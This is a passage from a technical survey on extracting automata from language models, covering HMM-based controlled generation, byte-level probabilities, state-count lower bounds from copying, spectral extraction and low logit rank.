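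Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced such a system, GeLaTo, in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*. They adapted GPT2-large, the second-largest version of GPT-2, to short everyday sentences, then trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on text sampled from it. Training used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states behind each text and adjusting the HMM's probabilities to fit them. Each of the 40 rounds used 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens, for a total of about 256 million tokens.

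Clustering can also help here by providing a starting point for the hidden states. GeLaTo does this with *latent variable distillation*, a technique from *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (2022). In that paper's example, which has a vocabulary of 33,278 tokens, the transformer BERT turns the text from each position onward into a vector. The method clusters these vectors and uses the cluster's number as the hidden state at that position. Each state therefore starts as a group of similar continuations, which resembles the Myhill–Nerode idea of defining a state by what can follow it.

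GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, works with a larger language model and accepts any requirement that a DFA can express. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states on 5 million samples generated from TULU2-7B. The HMM has about 2 billion parameters, compared with the language model's 7 billion, and about half of them describe transitions between hidden states. The computation added for each token grows with the number of edges in the guiding DFA and with the square of the number of hidden states.

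In tests on continuing stories with required phrases or lengths, Ctrl-G met the requirements every time, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of cases. When the text had to fit between two given passages, the rates were 100% and 36%. But these results don't measure how well the HMM matches TULU2-7B, because Ctrl-G succeeds by using the guiding DFA to rule out tokens that would make success impossible. With a less accurate HMM, Ctrl-G would still meet every requirement, and the main effect would be less natural text.

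Text quality is thus a better, though indirect, sign of fidelity. In the GeLaTo experiments, BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference sentences, rose as the HMM's fit to GPT2-large improved during training. On the same benchmark, Ctrl-G raised BLEU from 29.0 to 31.5, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to its larger HMM.

An HMM can also control a language model successfully while differing greatly from it. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, used HMMs trained on text from GPT2-large and Gemma 2B to avoid toxic language. They paired the HMM with a classifier that multiplies one weight per token, which let them compute the expected toxicity of all possible continuations exactly. The method slowed generation by only about 10%. In a later comparison on GPT2-large, such an HMM reduced the average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.016.

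That comparison comes from *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also found that an ordinary HMM can be nearly insensitive to important words. Words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after "they fired the employee after just one", but the HMM's predictions were almost the same.

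Part of the explanation is that an HMM can carry forward only a limited amount of information. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a prefix and its continuation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. The limit is 12 bits with 4,096 states and 15 bits with 32,768. Copying an arbitrary GPT-2 token, which would take an exact PDFA at least 50,257 states, requires up to 15.6 bits, so even the larger HMM could not always do it.

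But the "coach" example requires far less than 12 bits, so the limit alone can't explain it. The ordinary HMM also makes poor use of its states. Yidou-Weng and colleagues address this with LTLA, which lets the language model choose the state. A small additional layer takes the language model's hidden vector after a prefix and outputs a probability for each HMM state, which the HMM uses to predict the continuation. On texts of 32 tokens from GPT2-large, this reduced perplexity by about 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token. The average toxicity score hardly changed, falling from 0.016 to 0.015, so success at this task is a poor measure of how well an HMM matches the model.

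LTLA makes the HMM more accurate by having the transformer read the prefix, so that the HMM only has to predict continuations. An ordinary HMM can read the prefix by itself, updating its state probabilities at each token. With LTLA, someone inspecting the HMM can compute which texts are likely to follow from each state but can't see why a given prompt leads to that state, which is half of what an extracted automaton should explain.

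Even an ordinary HMM is difficult to read as a state machine. A DFA is in exactly one state after each prefix, while an HMM can spread its probability over thousands of states. To follow the effect of one token in the largest example, a reader would have to track changes in 32,768 probabilities. It is still possible to compute exact quantities from the HMM, such as the probability that a forbidden phrase will appear, but the results apply to the language model only as far as the HMM matches it on the text in question.

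## Does reading bytes or characters instead of tokens help?

Reading bytes cuts the alphabet to 256 symbols, but extra states and longer strings usually offset the work this saves at each state. Bytes are the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character typically takes three. An automaton over bytes has 256 transitions per state, compared with 50,257 for one over GPT-2's tokens. The byte automaton can be much smaller overall if only a few words affect the model's behaviour, but not if thousands of tokens each have their own effect.

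### One text, many tokenisations

A token-based model doesn't directly give probabilities for bytes. Its vocabulary contains whole words as well as fragments and single letters, so many token sequences can spell the same text. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) count 78 ways to spell "Hello, world" with GPT-2's tokens. Nearly all the probability falls on the standard tokenisation, the one the tokenizer produces.

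The standard tokenisation can cause wrong predictions when a text stops in the middle of a word. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". In the training data, " world" was normally a single token, so this sequence is very unusual, and the model's most likely continuation is the misspelling "Hello, worlwide".

The correct probability of the next letter after "Hello, worl" depends on every token sequence whose text begins with "Hello, worl" and would no longer do so without the last token. Vieira and colleagues call the set of these sequences the covering of "Hello, worl". It has 36,608 members, but the sequence "Hello", ",", " world" alone has 98% of the total probability. The probability that the next letter is d is the total for the covering of "Hello, world" divided by the total for the covering of "Hello, worl".

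### Computing next-byte probabilities

The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues build it byte by byte and keep only the most probable parts:

1. Start with the empty token sequence, which has probability 1.
2. For each new byte, look at every sequence kept so far. If its last token extends past the current position, keep the sequence only if the token's next byte matches. If the sequence ends exactly there, extend it with every token that starts with the new byte, and multiply by the model's probability for that token.
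3. Put sequences in the same group if they differ only in an unfinished last token. Keep the K most probable groups.
4. To predict the next byte, add up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with each possible byte, and divide by the total.

A prefix tree speeds up the second step. It stores tokens by spelling, so "foo" and "food" share the path f, o, o, and a single byte can rule out a whole branch of tokens. In the worst case, the work per byte is still proportional to K times the vocabulary size.

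Vieira and colleagues tested the method on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set. The error in this table is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between next-byte distributions:

| Groups kept (K) | Error, Llama 3.2 1B | Bytes per second | Error, Llama 3.1 8B | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00025 | 115 | 0.00016 | 36 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 65 | 0.00004 | 27 |
| 32 | 0.00004 | 21 | 0.00003 | 11 |
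| 128 | reference | 5 | reference | 3 |

The errors are relative to the version with 128 groups, because the exact sum is too large to compute. They are far smaller than the errors of about 0.18 from a common shortcut, which drops the last token of the prompt and lets the model replace it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the covering by leaving out token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. For byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, checking each pair of neighbouring tokens is enough to identify these sequences. All but the last few bytes of the text then have only one possible tokenisation. On random 100-character passages, the paper's system, ByteSampler, had to run the model on an average of 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 for the standard tokenisation and about 2 × 10^30 for the full covering.

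This makes queries fast enough to be practical. With a Llama model of one billion parameters, ByteSampler processed 620 bytes per second on 100-byte passages, while the method of Vieira and colleagues processed 118 with K = 3 and predicted the text equally well. At 620 bytes per second, a million strings of 180 bytes take about three and a half days. Generating text byte by byte is still slow. Llama 3.1 8B produced 37 bytes per second this way, compared with 183 when it generated whole tokens.

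The two methods define slightly different byte models, and it is unclear how much the difference matters. Vieira and colleagues found that counting non-standard tokenisations lowered the average surprise of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, so the model gave these tokenisations appreciable probability. Hayase and colleagues blocked invalid next tokens in OLMo 2 1B and found a change of only 0.0003 nats (about 0.0004 bits) per byte. The two groups used different models and texts, and they note that earlier studies also disagree.

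If the target is the truncated support, it also matters whether the cut-off applies to tokens or to bytes. Suppose ten tokens that start with "s" have a probability of 0.03 each. A cut-off of 0.05 on tokens removes all ten, but the same cut-off on bytes keeps "s", which has a total probability of 0.3. An automaton extracted with a byte-level cut-off can therefore describe a different language from one extracted with a token-level cut-off. ByteSampler can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the tokens before adding up their probabilities.

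### From symbols to states

A byte automaton needs additional states for partly spelled tokens. After it reads the bytes "gover", its state must encode these letters as well as any information it stored before the word began. A token automaton doesn't need these states because it reads " government" in one step.

These states come from converting tokens to bytes. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) represents the conversion as a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads tokens and outputs bytes. The transducer has a chain of states for each token, so its size is proportional to the vocabulary.

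A prefix tree needs fewer states because tokens share their beginnings. It still has at least as many branches as there are tokens, since each token ends at a different point. For example, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) uses a toy vocabulary that includes "foo", "for" and "food". A token automaton has three transitions for these tokens at each state, while the tree has five, leading to f, fo, foo, for and food.

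GPT-2 has 50,256 text tokens and one end marker, so its tree must have at least 50,256 branches. If the tokens average six or seven bytes, the upper limit is about 330,000, which the tree would reach only if no two tokens shared a beginning. Only beginnings that can be followed by more bytes need extra states. There must be at least about 200 of them, because each point in the tree has at most 256 branches. Real words branch far less, so 50,000, or about one per token, is a reasonable rough estimate.

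### Two worked examples

Reading bytes works well for the classifier of positive phrases from the earlier example. Suppose its vocabulary now has 50,257 whole words, separated by spaces, and only "not", "good", "great", "bad" and "awful" affect the result. The token automaton still has four states (Plain, Negated, Positive and Negative), so it has 4 × 50,257 = 201,028 transitions.

A byte automaton has to track the spelling of only the five words that matter. These words have 19 different beginnings, counting the complete words, and each beginning needs a state. Complete words need one because "not" could still become "note". One more state covers the gap between words, and another covers the inside of any other word. Plain and Negated each need all 21 states. Positive and Negative need only one each, because nothing that follows can change the result. The total is 44 states and 44 × 256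 = 11,264 transitions, about 18 times fewer than with tokens.

The result is very different for a general automaton with 100 states over GPT-2's vocabulary, in which any token can lead anywhere. With 50,000 unfinished beginnings, each of the 100 states needs its own copy of the tree:

| | Classifier, tokens | Classifier, bytes | General automaton, tokens | General automaton, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
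| Symbols | 50,257 | 256 | 50,257 | 256 |
| States | 4 | 44 | 100 | about 5 million |
| Transitions | 201,028 | 11,264 | 5.0 million | about 1.3 billion |

Most of the 1.3 billion transitions lead to byte strings that don't spell any token, and next-byte probabilities can help a learner skip them. But at least 5 million transitions remain, since every copy of the tree has at least one branch per token.

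Some copies could share states, for instance where the same last few letters lead to the same result. But identifying the general automaton takes about 33 million bits, as calculated earlier, and there are too few byte automata with under about 9,800 states to represent all the possibilities, assuming each text has only one tokenisation. Reading bytes also doesn't reduce the 33 million bits that a learner has to collect from yes/no answers.

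Merging tokens is better when the right classes are known. With four classes, the classifier needs only 16 transitions, compared with 11,264 for bytes. With bytes, nobody has to choose the classes in advance, but a learner still needs a counterexample containing "awful" to discover that the word matters, because random bytes will almost never spell it.

Using bytes also helps little if a cut-off has already removed most tokens. A 100-state automaton can then have 2,000 transitions left. Spelling these out in bytes, at an average of 4.5 bytes per token, could produce as many as 9,000 transitions and add thousands of states.

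### Longer strings and harder checks

English text averages about 4.5 characters per token with OLMo 2's tokenizer, according to Hayase and colleagues, so a string of 40 tokens becomes about 180 bytes. The ratio depends on the text. In an example from Guidance AI's *llg go brrr*, 39 bytes of JSON make up 12 tokens.

Making strings 4.5 times longer adds only about two steps to a binary search, so the number of queries needed to process a counterexample hardly changes. But a dependency that spans 100 tokens spans about 450 bytes, and the automaton has to retain the information across all of them.

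Exhaustive checking is harder with bytes than with tokens. A secret trigger of three tokens is about 13 bytes long, and there are 2 × 10^31 byte strings of that length. The tester could try only strings made of three tokens, but that leaves the same 127 trillion possibilities as the token alphabet.

### When a text can be split in several ways

Adding up the probabilities of several tokenisations can make a simple model complicated. Vieira and colleagues use a vocabulary with only the tokens a and aa to show how quickly the number of tokenisations grows. With these two tokens, a string of ten a's can be split in 89 ways.

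Suppose a model always gives the token `a` probability 0.5, the token `aa` 0.3 and stopping 0.2. A PDFA over tokens needs one state. In the byte model, the probability of stopping is 0.2 at the start, 0.125 after one `a`, 0.157 after two and 0.144 after three. It changes by smaller and smaller amounts but never repeats, so an exact PDFA over bytes would need infinitely many states.

A weighted automaton of dimension 2 can represent this byte model exactly. Its two numbers track the probability that a token has just ended and the probability that the text is halfway through aa. A PDFA could also approximate the model with a few states by grouping distributions that are equal within a tolerance. If only standard tokenisations count, which here use aa as often as possible, two states are enough, one for an even number of a's and one for an odd number. ByteSampler's rule can therefore simplify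 the automaton as well as speed up queries, but it changes the distribution if the model gives much probability to other tokenisations.

### Models trained on bytes

Some language models are trained to read bytes. Each text then has only one representation, and the model gives next-byte probabilities directly, so there is no covering to approximate.

These models take more compute to run because their strings are longer, so many designs group bytes internally. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, divides text into patches whose length depends on how uncertain the next byte is. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that this model matches token-based models at scale. Hayase and colleagues warn that patches may cause problems similar to those that arise when a prompt ends in the middle of a token.

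Plain transformers can also learn from bytes without such a design. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Byte Language Models*, 2026) found that, with the help of two training techniques, their byte models consistently outperformed token models as size increased. The byte models also learned to collect information about nearby text at certain positions, much as if they were dividing the text into tokens. When the researchers restricted up to a quarter of the middle layers to these positions, the models maintained their performance on other tasks.

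Training on bytes makes queries simpler, but it doesn't make the automaton smaller. Whether two prefixes can be distinguished depends only on the probabilities the model gives to texts, not on how it computes them. If a byte-trained model and a token model converted to bytes gave every text the same probability, their smallest exact byte automata would be identical, including the states for partly spelled words.

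## Why does a long context defeat a finite-state summary?

A finite-state machine needs a separate state for each combination of facts it may have to remember, so every additional bit of memory doubles the number of states. Ten yes/no facts take 2^10 = 1,024 states, and b bits take 2^b. A GPT-2 token carries up to 15.6 bits, and current language models can recall details from texts of tens of thousands of tokens. Merging tokens or reading bytes doesn't prevent this exponential growth in the number of states.

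### The cost of repeating a text

Suppose a model can repeat any text of m tokens on request. For any two different texts u and v of this length, the model continues the prompt "Repeat: u" with u, but not the prompt "Repeat: v". The continuation u therefore distinguishes the two prompts, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem an exact DFA has to keep them in different states. This holds for every pair of texts, so the DFA needs at least |Σ|^m states, one for each text. For ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 50,257^10, or about 10^47. An exact PDFA needs just as many, as it did for copying a single token.

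If the target is the truncated support, the base of this power is smaller, but the number of forms still grows exponentially with the passage's length. With a cut-off of 0.05, at most 20 tokens remain at each step, so a ten-token passage that the model writes and later repeats can take at most 20^10 forms, or about 10^13. Even if only two tokens remain at each step, a 100-token passage can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30.

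The argument also holds when the model has to repeat only a small part of the text. Suppose the prompt lists 20 people with seven-digit phone numbers and then asks for one of the numbers. The automaton reads the list before the question, so its state has to record all 20 numbers. This takes 10^140 states.

Allowing some errors makes little difference. By a standard result in information theory, recalling any one of b random bits with 98% accuracy still takes at least 0.86b bits of memory. For 100 bits, that is about 7 × 10^25 states, compared with 10^30 with no errors allowed.

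Requiring an automaton to copy only some of the texts doesn't help much. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a machine with s states can copy at most a fraction s/|Σ|^m of all texts of m tokens. Each state leads to only one output, so s states can produce at most s different copies. With a billion states, a machine could copy only about one in 10^38 ten-token texts. Choosing the output at random doesn't help either, because the probabilities of all the outputs from one state add up to 1.

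Neural networks avoid this problem because they don't list their states. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. An automaton with one state for each setting of those numbers would need 2^32,000 states. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the text into a fixed set of numbers. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and writing the token that followed them.

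### Do models use this much memory?

Tests of recall suggest that transformers can retrieve details from a long context that a fixed-size summary loses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares transformers with "linear" models, which compress all preceding text into a state of fixed size. The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and had to retrieve statements that the researchers had interleaved with unrelated text from Wikipedia. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, and the linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73%. The linear models had matched the transformers on standard benchmarks, so good average performance is weak evidence of good recall.

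Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. Mamba, a family of models with a fixed-size state, was better at predicting ordinary text than Pythia, a family of transformers, but much worse at looking up numbers in a phone book.

Recall also works over much longer texts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports 98% to 100% accuracy for all five models it covers at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, the results depended on the prompt's format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled only 38% of the facts from plain text, but 82% to 87% from three other formats.

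Copying ordinary prose is a weaker test of memory because a model can guess many of the words. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on a passage it has already read with its accuracy on the same passage when it hasn't, since only the difference is evidence of memory.

Exact copying also seems unreliable. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made of two symbols and turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of inputs, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. In another experiment, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied the string correctly less often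 when more blocks remained intact. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols, much like the transformer that Jelassi and colleagues constructed, and find the wrong one when the text repeats itself.

These failures hardly weaken the bound, because a DFA needs a separate state for every text that the model copies correctly. If the model could copy only one in a billion ten-token texts, the DFA would still need 10^38 states. The oversized automata extracted from imperfect networks also show that errors do not necessarily reduce the number of states.

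### The context window as a limit

One reply is that every real model is finite-state, because it can read only a limited number of tokens at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) develops this view. For a window of N tokens, the states are all texts of up to N tokens. Reading a token adds it to the end of the text, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. Each state has the model's next-token distribution for its text.

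This construction is exact, and it is practical for a tiny model. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They queried the model on all 14 texts and wrote down the 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities.

A model with vocabulary Σ and a context window of N tokens has on the order of |Σ|^N states. GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, has about 10^9,628 states. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9,632 and note that GPT-3 was trained on only 5 × 10^11 tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of 512,000 tokens, the number of states would have about 2.4 million digits.

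Some of these states may be equivalent, so the smallest automaton can have fewer. But if the model can copy any text that fits in the window alongside its copy, the automaton must still have at least about |Σ|^(N/2) states. If the model can answer a question about any token in a nearly full window, the number stays close to |Σ|^N.

The finite-state view can still be useful for proofs, which don't require listing the states. Zekri and colleagues prove that if a model keeps generating text, the probabilities of the possible windows eventually settle into a distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. But their bound on how soon this happens depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in N steps. The probabilities of all |Σ|^N windows add up to 1, so ε can't exceed 1/|Σ|^N. For GPT-3, the bound is therefore uninformative for the first 10^9,000 tokens.

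Fixed precision also makes a transformer finite-state, even if its context window is unlimited. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent finite automaton at most doubly exponential in the transformer's size, and that some transformers need one that large. They construct transformers that can check a counter running up to 2^(2^N), where N is now a measure of the transformer's size. The shortest text such a transformer accepts has doubly exponential length. If a DFA accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than the DFA has states, because a shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. The equivalent DFA must therefore have a doubly exponential number of states. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) is about 10^308. These transformers are artificial, so the result describes the worst case and is not an estimate for trained models.

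### Using rank instead of counting rows

A weighted automaton can sometimes avoid this growth, as in the earlier example that counts the a's in a string. The Hankel matrix shows how large such an automaton has to be. It has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry is f(ps), the model's value on the joined string. For the counting example, it begins like this:

| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by a | followed by aa |
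|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each additional a produces a new row, so no DFA can do the counting. But the third row is twice the second minus the first, and every later row is also a combination of the first two. The matrix therefore has rank 2, the number of rows needed to express all the others as weighted sums. By a theorem that Schützenberger published in 1961, the smallest weighted automaton for a function has a dimension equal to the rank of the function's Hankel matrix. If the rank is infinite, no weighted automaton computes the function.

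Spectral extraction uses this theorem to build the automaton:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, and query the model on every combination.
2. Split the resulting table into components with a singular value decomposition, which orders them by size, and keep the r largest. If the table has rank r, this loses nothing.
3. For each symbol, fill a shifted table by inserting that symbol between every prefix and every suffix.
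4. Express each shifted table in terms of the r components. The coefficients form the automaton's matrix for that symbol.

The counting example is small enough to solve without the decomposition, using the rows for the empty prefix and for a. Appending a to the empty prefix gives a, and appending it again gives aa, whose row is 2 times the row for a minus the row for the empty prefix. The matrix for a therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The matrix for b is the identity. The automaton starts with (1, 0) and reaches (−2, 3) after aaa. Multiplying by the final column, which contains the two prefixes' values, 0 and 1, gives the correct count of 3.

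This automaton is exact, but its states are hard to interpret. After aaa, its state is "minus 2 times the empty string plus 3 times a", which a reader could not recognise as a situation in a text.

Copying also defeats weighted automata. Let the rows be prompts to repeat each of the |Σ|^m texts, and let the columns be the possible copies. If the model copies perfectly, each row has a single positive entry, in a column of its own. No row is then a combination of the others, so the rank is |Σ|^m, the same as the DFA's number of states. The rank is the same under imperfect copying, as long as each correct copy has a probability above 0.5. Dividing each row by the probability of its prompt leaves the rank unchanged and makes the row's entries add up to at most 1. The entry for the correct copy is then larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, and a matrix with this property always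 has full rank.

A lower-rank approximation doesn't help if all texts count equally. For perfect copying, the best approximation of rank r misses a fraction 1 − r/|Σ|^m of the table, measured by the sum of squared entries. With ten tokens and r = 1 billion, it misses nearly all of the table.

### Spectral extraction from a transformer

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose spectral extraction for one-layer transformers in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Such a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token so far, with weights that depend on the latest token. They first show that a recurrent network can compute this average while reading the text once, by updating a running average and the logarithm of the total weight at every token.

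This recurrent network needs the latest token from the start, because that token determines all the weights, so the calculation has to begin again each time the text grows by one token. If the model ignores word order, a network could run one such calculation for each of the 50,257 possible latest tokens. The proof doesn't cover transformers with several layers, such as GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12.

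In the second step, Agarwal and colleagues apply spectral extraction to the recurrent network. They use all texts of at most θ tokens as prefixes and as suffixes, which gives a table with about |Σ|^(2θ) cells. The shifted tables multiply this number by |Σ|. For GPT-2's vocabulary and 10,000 queries per second, the cost is:

| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes, and as many suffixes | 50,258 | 2.5 billion |
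| Cells in the main table | 2.5 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Cells in the shifted tables | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Time with one cell per query | 400 years | 1 trillion years |
| Time if each query returns a full distribution | 3 days | 20 million years |

Three days of computing for θ = 1 would be feasible, but the guarantee would then cover only texts of one token, and even θ = 2 would exclude nearly every sentence. The error bound includes the total probability the model assigns to texts longer than θ tokens, so it is useful only if the model rarely generates such texts.

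Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the method or tested it on a real transformer. They describe the exponential growth as a fundamental bottleneck and suggest sampling parts of the table instead. A sample of 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 suffixes has 100 million cells, which would take about three hours to fill. But sampling only reduces the computation. If the model can copy, the full matrix still has an enormous rank, and a small sample may contain no prompts that reveal it.

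One proposed test checks whether a model's distribution is close to that of a known weighted automaton. The number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible texts. For texts of up to ten tokens, that is more than 10^23 samples.

### How far back do predictions depend on the text?

Most text doesn't require the model to repeat anything, so a compact automaton might still predict it well. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context a model needs to predict the next token. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They kept only cases where the model predicted the actual next token correctly and confidently. They then hid everything except the last 32 tokens and revealed earlier tokens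 until the model again ranked the correct token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

This test favors short contexts because it leaves out tokens that were hard for the model to predict and ignores the rest of the distribution. When Vakilian and colleagues compared whole distributions and required close agreement, short contexts sufficed much less often. Many of the shorter texts needed nearly all of their context.

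Even the favourable figure doesn't imply a small automaton, because there are about 10^451 possible sequences of 96 tokens and about 10^150 of 32. The result shows where the relevant information usually is, but not how much of it an automaton would have to store. The remaining cases also accumulate over a passage. If 20% of all tokens needed a longer context, a passage of 100 tokens would contain about 20 of them.

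### Low rank in the logits

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a more direct argument for compact summaries. It studies a matrix that resembles the Hankel matrix but contains logits. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens at that step. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a "history", the beginning of a text. Each column corresponds to a "future", a possible continuation, paired with one token that might follow it. The entry is that token's logit after the history followed by the future.

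The main experiment used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. The histories were 50 to 200 characters long and the futures up to 150. The models tested included OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. Because OLMo's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, storing the whole matrix was not feasible, so the experiment kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

The singular values, which measure the size of the matrix's components, fell roughly as i^(−α), where i is a component's position when they are ordered from largest to smallest. If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error no matter how large the matrix becomes, but if α is below 0.5, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix to keep the error small. OLMo-7b had an α of about 0.536, while OLMo-1b before training had an α of only about 0.374, so the model learns this structure.

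A value of 0.536 is only just above the limit, and Golowich and colleagues note that the estimate tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. Their extrapolation to all possible texts is therefore uncertain. The experiment also doesn't test long contexts, since a history and a future together have fewer than 80 tokens at about 4.5 characters per token.

The structure is nevertheless strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues approximated the logits for each of 50 prompts by a weighted sum of the logits for other histories. They then generated 15 tokens using only OLMo-1b's outputs for those other histories, each extended with the tokens generated so far. The results were closer to the model's own distribution than those of OLMo-1b when it saw only the last five tokens. This remained true when they shuffled all the tokens among the histories, which turned them into nonsense, although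 the match became worse.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured how quickly the approximation improves with rank, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens generated with OLMo2-1b. For ranks d between 5 and 500, the average error in the logits fell roughly as d^(−0.1). Raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduced the error by only about 37%. At that rate, halving the error would take a rank about 1,000 times higher.

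### Why low rank and copying are compatible

Low rank in the logits doesn't contradict the copying bound, because taking logarithms changes the rank. Each column of the Hankel matrix stands for a complete copy, so an entry is high only if every token is right, whereas each column of the logit matrix concerns a single token. When a model copies a string of n bits, the logit for the next bit depends on only one bit of the original. Golowich and colleagues prove that n + 1 dimensions are enough to approximate perfect copying as closely as desired, with one for each bit and one that is always 1. The Hankel matrix for the same task has rank 2^n.

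The construction extends to tokens by giving each one a 16-bit code. Ten GPT-2 tokens then need 161 dimensions, while a DFA needs 10^47 states. But the 161 numbers still take a different combination of values for each of the 10^47 texts. The description is compact because it gives rules for updating the numbers instead of listing the states.

The measurements are also averages, while the copying bound concerns exact agreement. Golowich and colleagues combined histories and futures from different texts, and a random continuation almost never contains a request to repeat the history before it. The second paper explicitly defines approximate low rank as a small average error over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own text. As with random-sampling tests, an automaton can have a small average error and still fail every time a user types "Repeat this list", if such requests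 are rare in the model's own text.

### From low rank to an automaton

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model with logit rank d is equivalent to an input-switched affine network (ISAN). This network has a hidden vector of d numbers. After reading each token, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that depends on the token and its position in the text. Another matrix turns the vector into logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Without the softmax, the network would be close to a weighted automaton.

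The algorithm for learning an ISAN resembles L*. It keeps a table of histories and futures and adds a history when its row is not a weighted sum of the existing rows, whereas L* adds one when its row differs from all the others. If the model has sequences of T tokens and an exact logit rank of d, the table can grow at most dT times. The algorithm must query the model because example texts alone are not enough. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a rule that depends on whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such a rule from noisy examples.

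Real models have only approximately low rank, and the error falls much more slowly than the guarantee in the second paper requires. The guarantee assumes an error of 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C, while the observed error is about 1/d^0.1. Even so, a simplified version of the algorithm extracted a rank-4,000 model from TinyStories-8M, a small model of children's stories, and the extracted model wrote readable sentences such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

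Such a machine is too large for people to read. A single 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, twice the number of parameters in TinyStories-8M. For OLMo-1b, a general ISAN of rank 500 would need 25 billion numbers for the token matrices at each position, while the model itself has about 1 billion parameters.

The softmax also rules out exact calculations that HMMs allow, such as finding the probability that a forbidden phrase will appear. Those calculations rely on adding and multiplying matrices, but an ISAN applies the softmax, which is nonlinear, after every token. One generally has to estimate the probability by sampling, as with the original model.

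## Does limiting the model to a narrow task make querying feasible?

Limiting the model to a narrow task makes querying feasible if the task needs only a few output symbols. Researchers have extracted automata from models with up to 30 billion parameters, often within minutes, by fixing the prompt, allowing only certain outputs and cutting off improbable tokens. But such an automaton describes the model only under those limits, and sometimes it does little more than reproduce the limits themselves.

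### Combining three limits

Fixing the prompt means putting the same text in front of every query. The automaton reads only what comes after the prompt, so even a 10,000-token prompt adds no states. Copying an arbitrary sequence of ten GPT-2 tokens takes about 10^47 states, but if the ten tokens are always the same, there is only one correct output. A DFA for that output needs 12 states, one for each number of tokens written so far (0 to 10) plus a dead state.

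A guiding automaton, or guide, can reduce the alphabet by allowing only certain outputs, as in constrained decoding. A smaller alphabet can make exhaustive checking feasible. With 13 symbols, testing a nine-state automaton while allowing for two extra states takes 9 × 13³, or about 20,000, strings, not counting the suffixes that tell states apart. The same test would take about a million billion strings with GPT-2's vocabulary.

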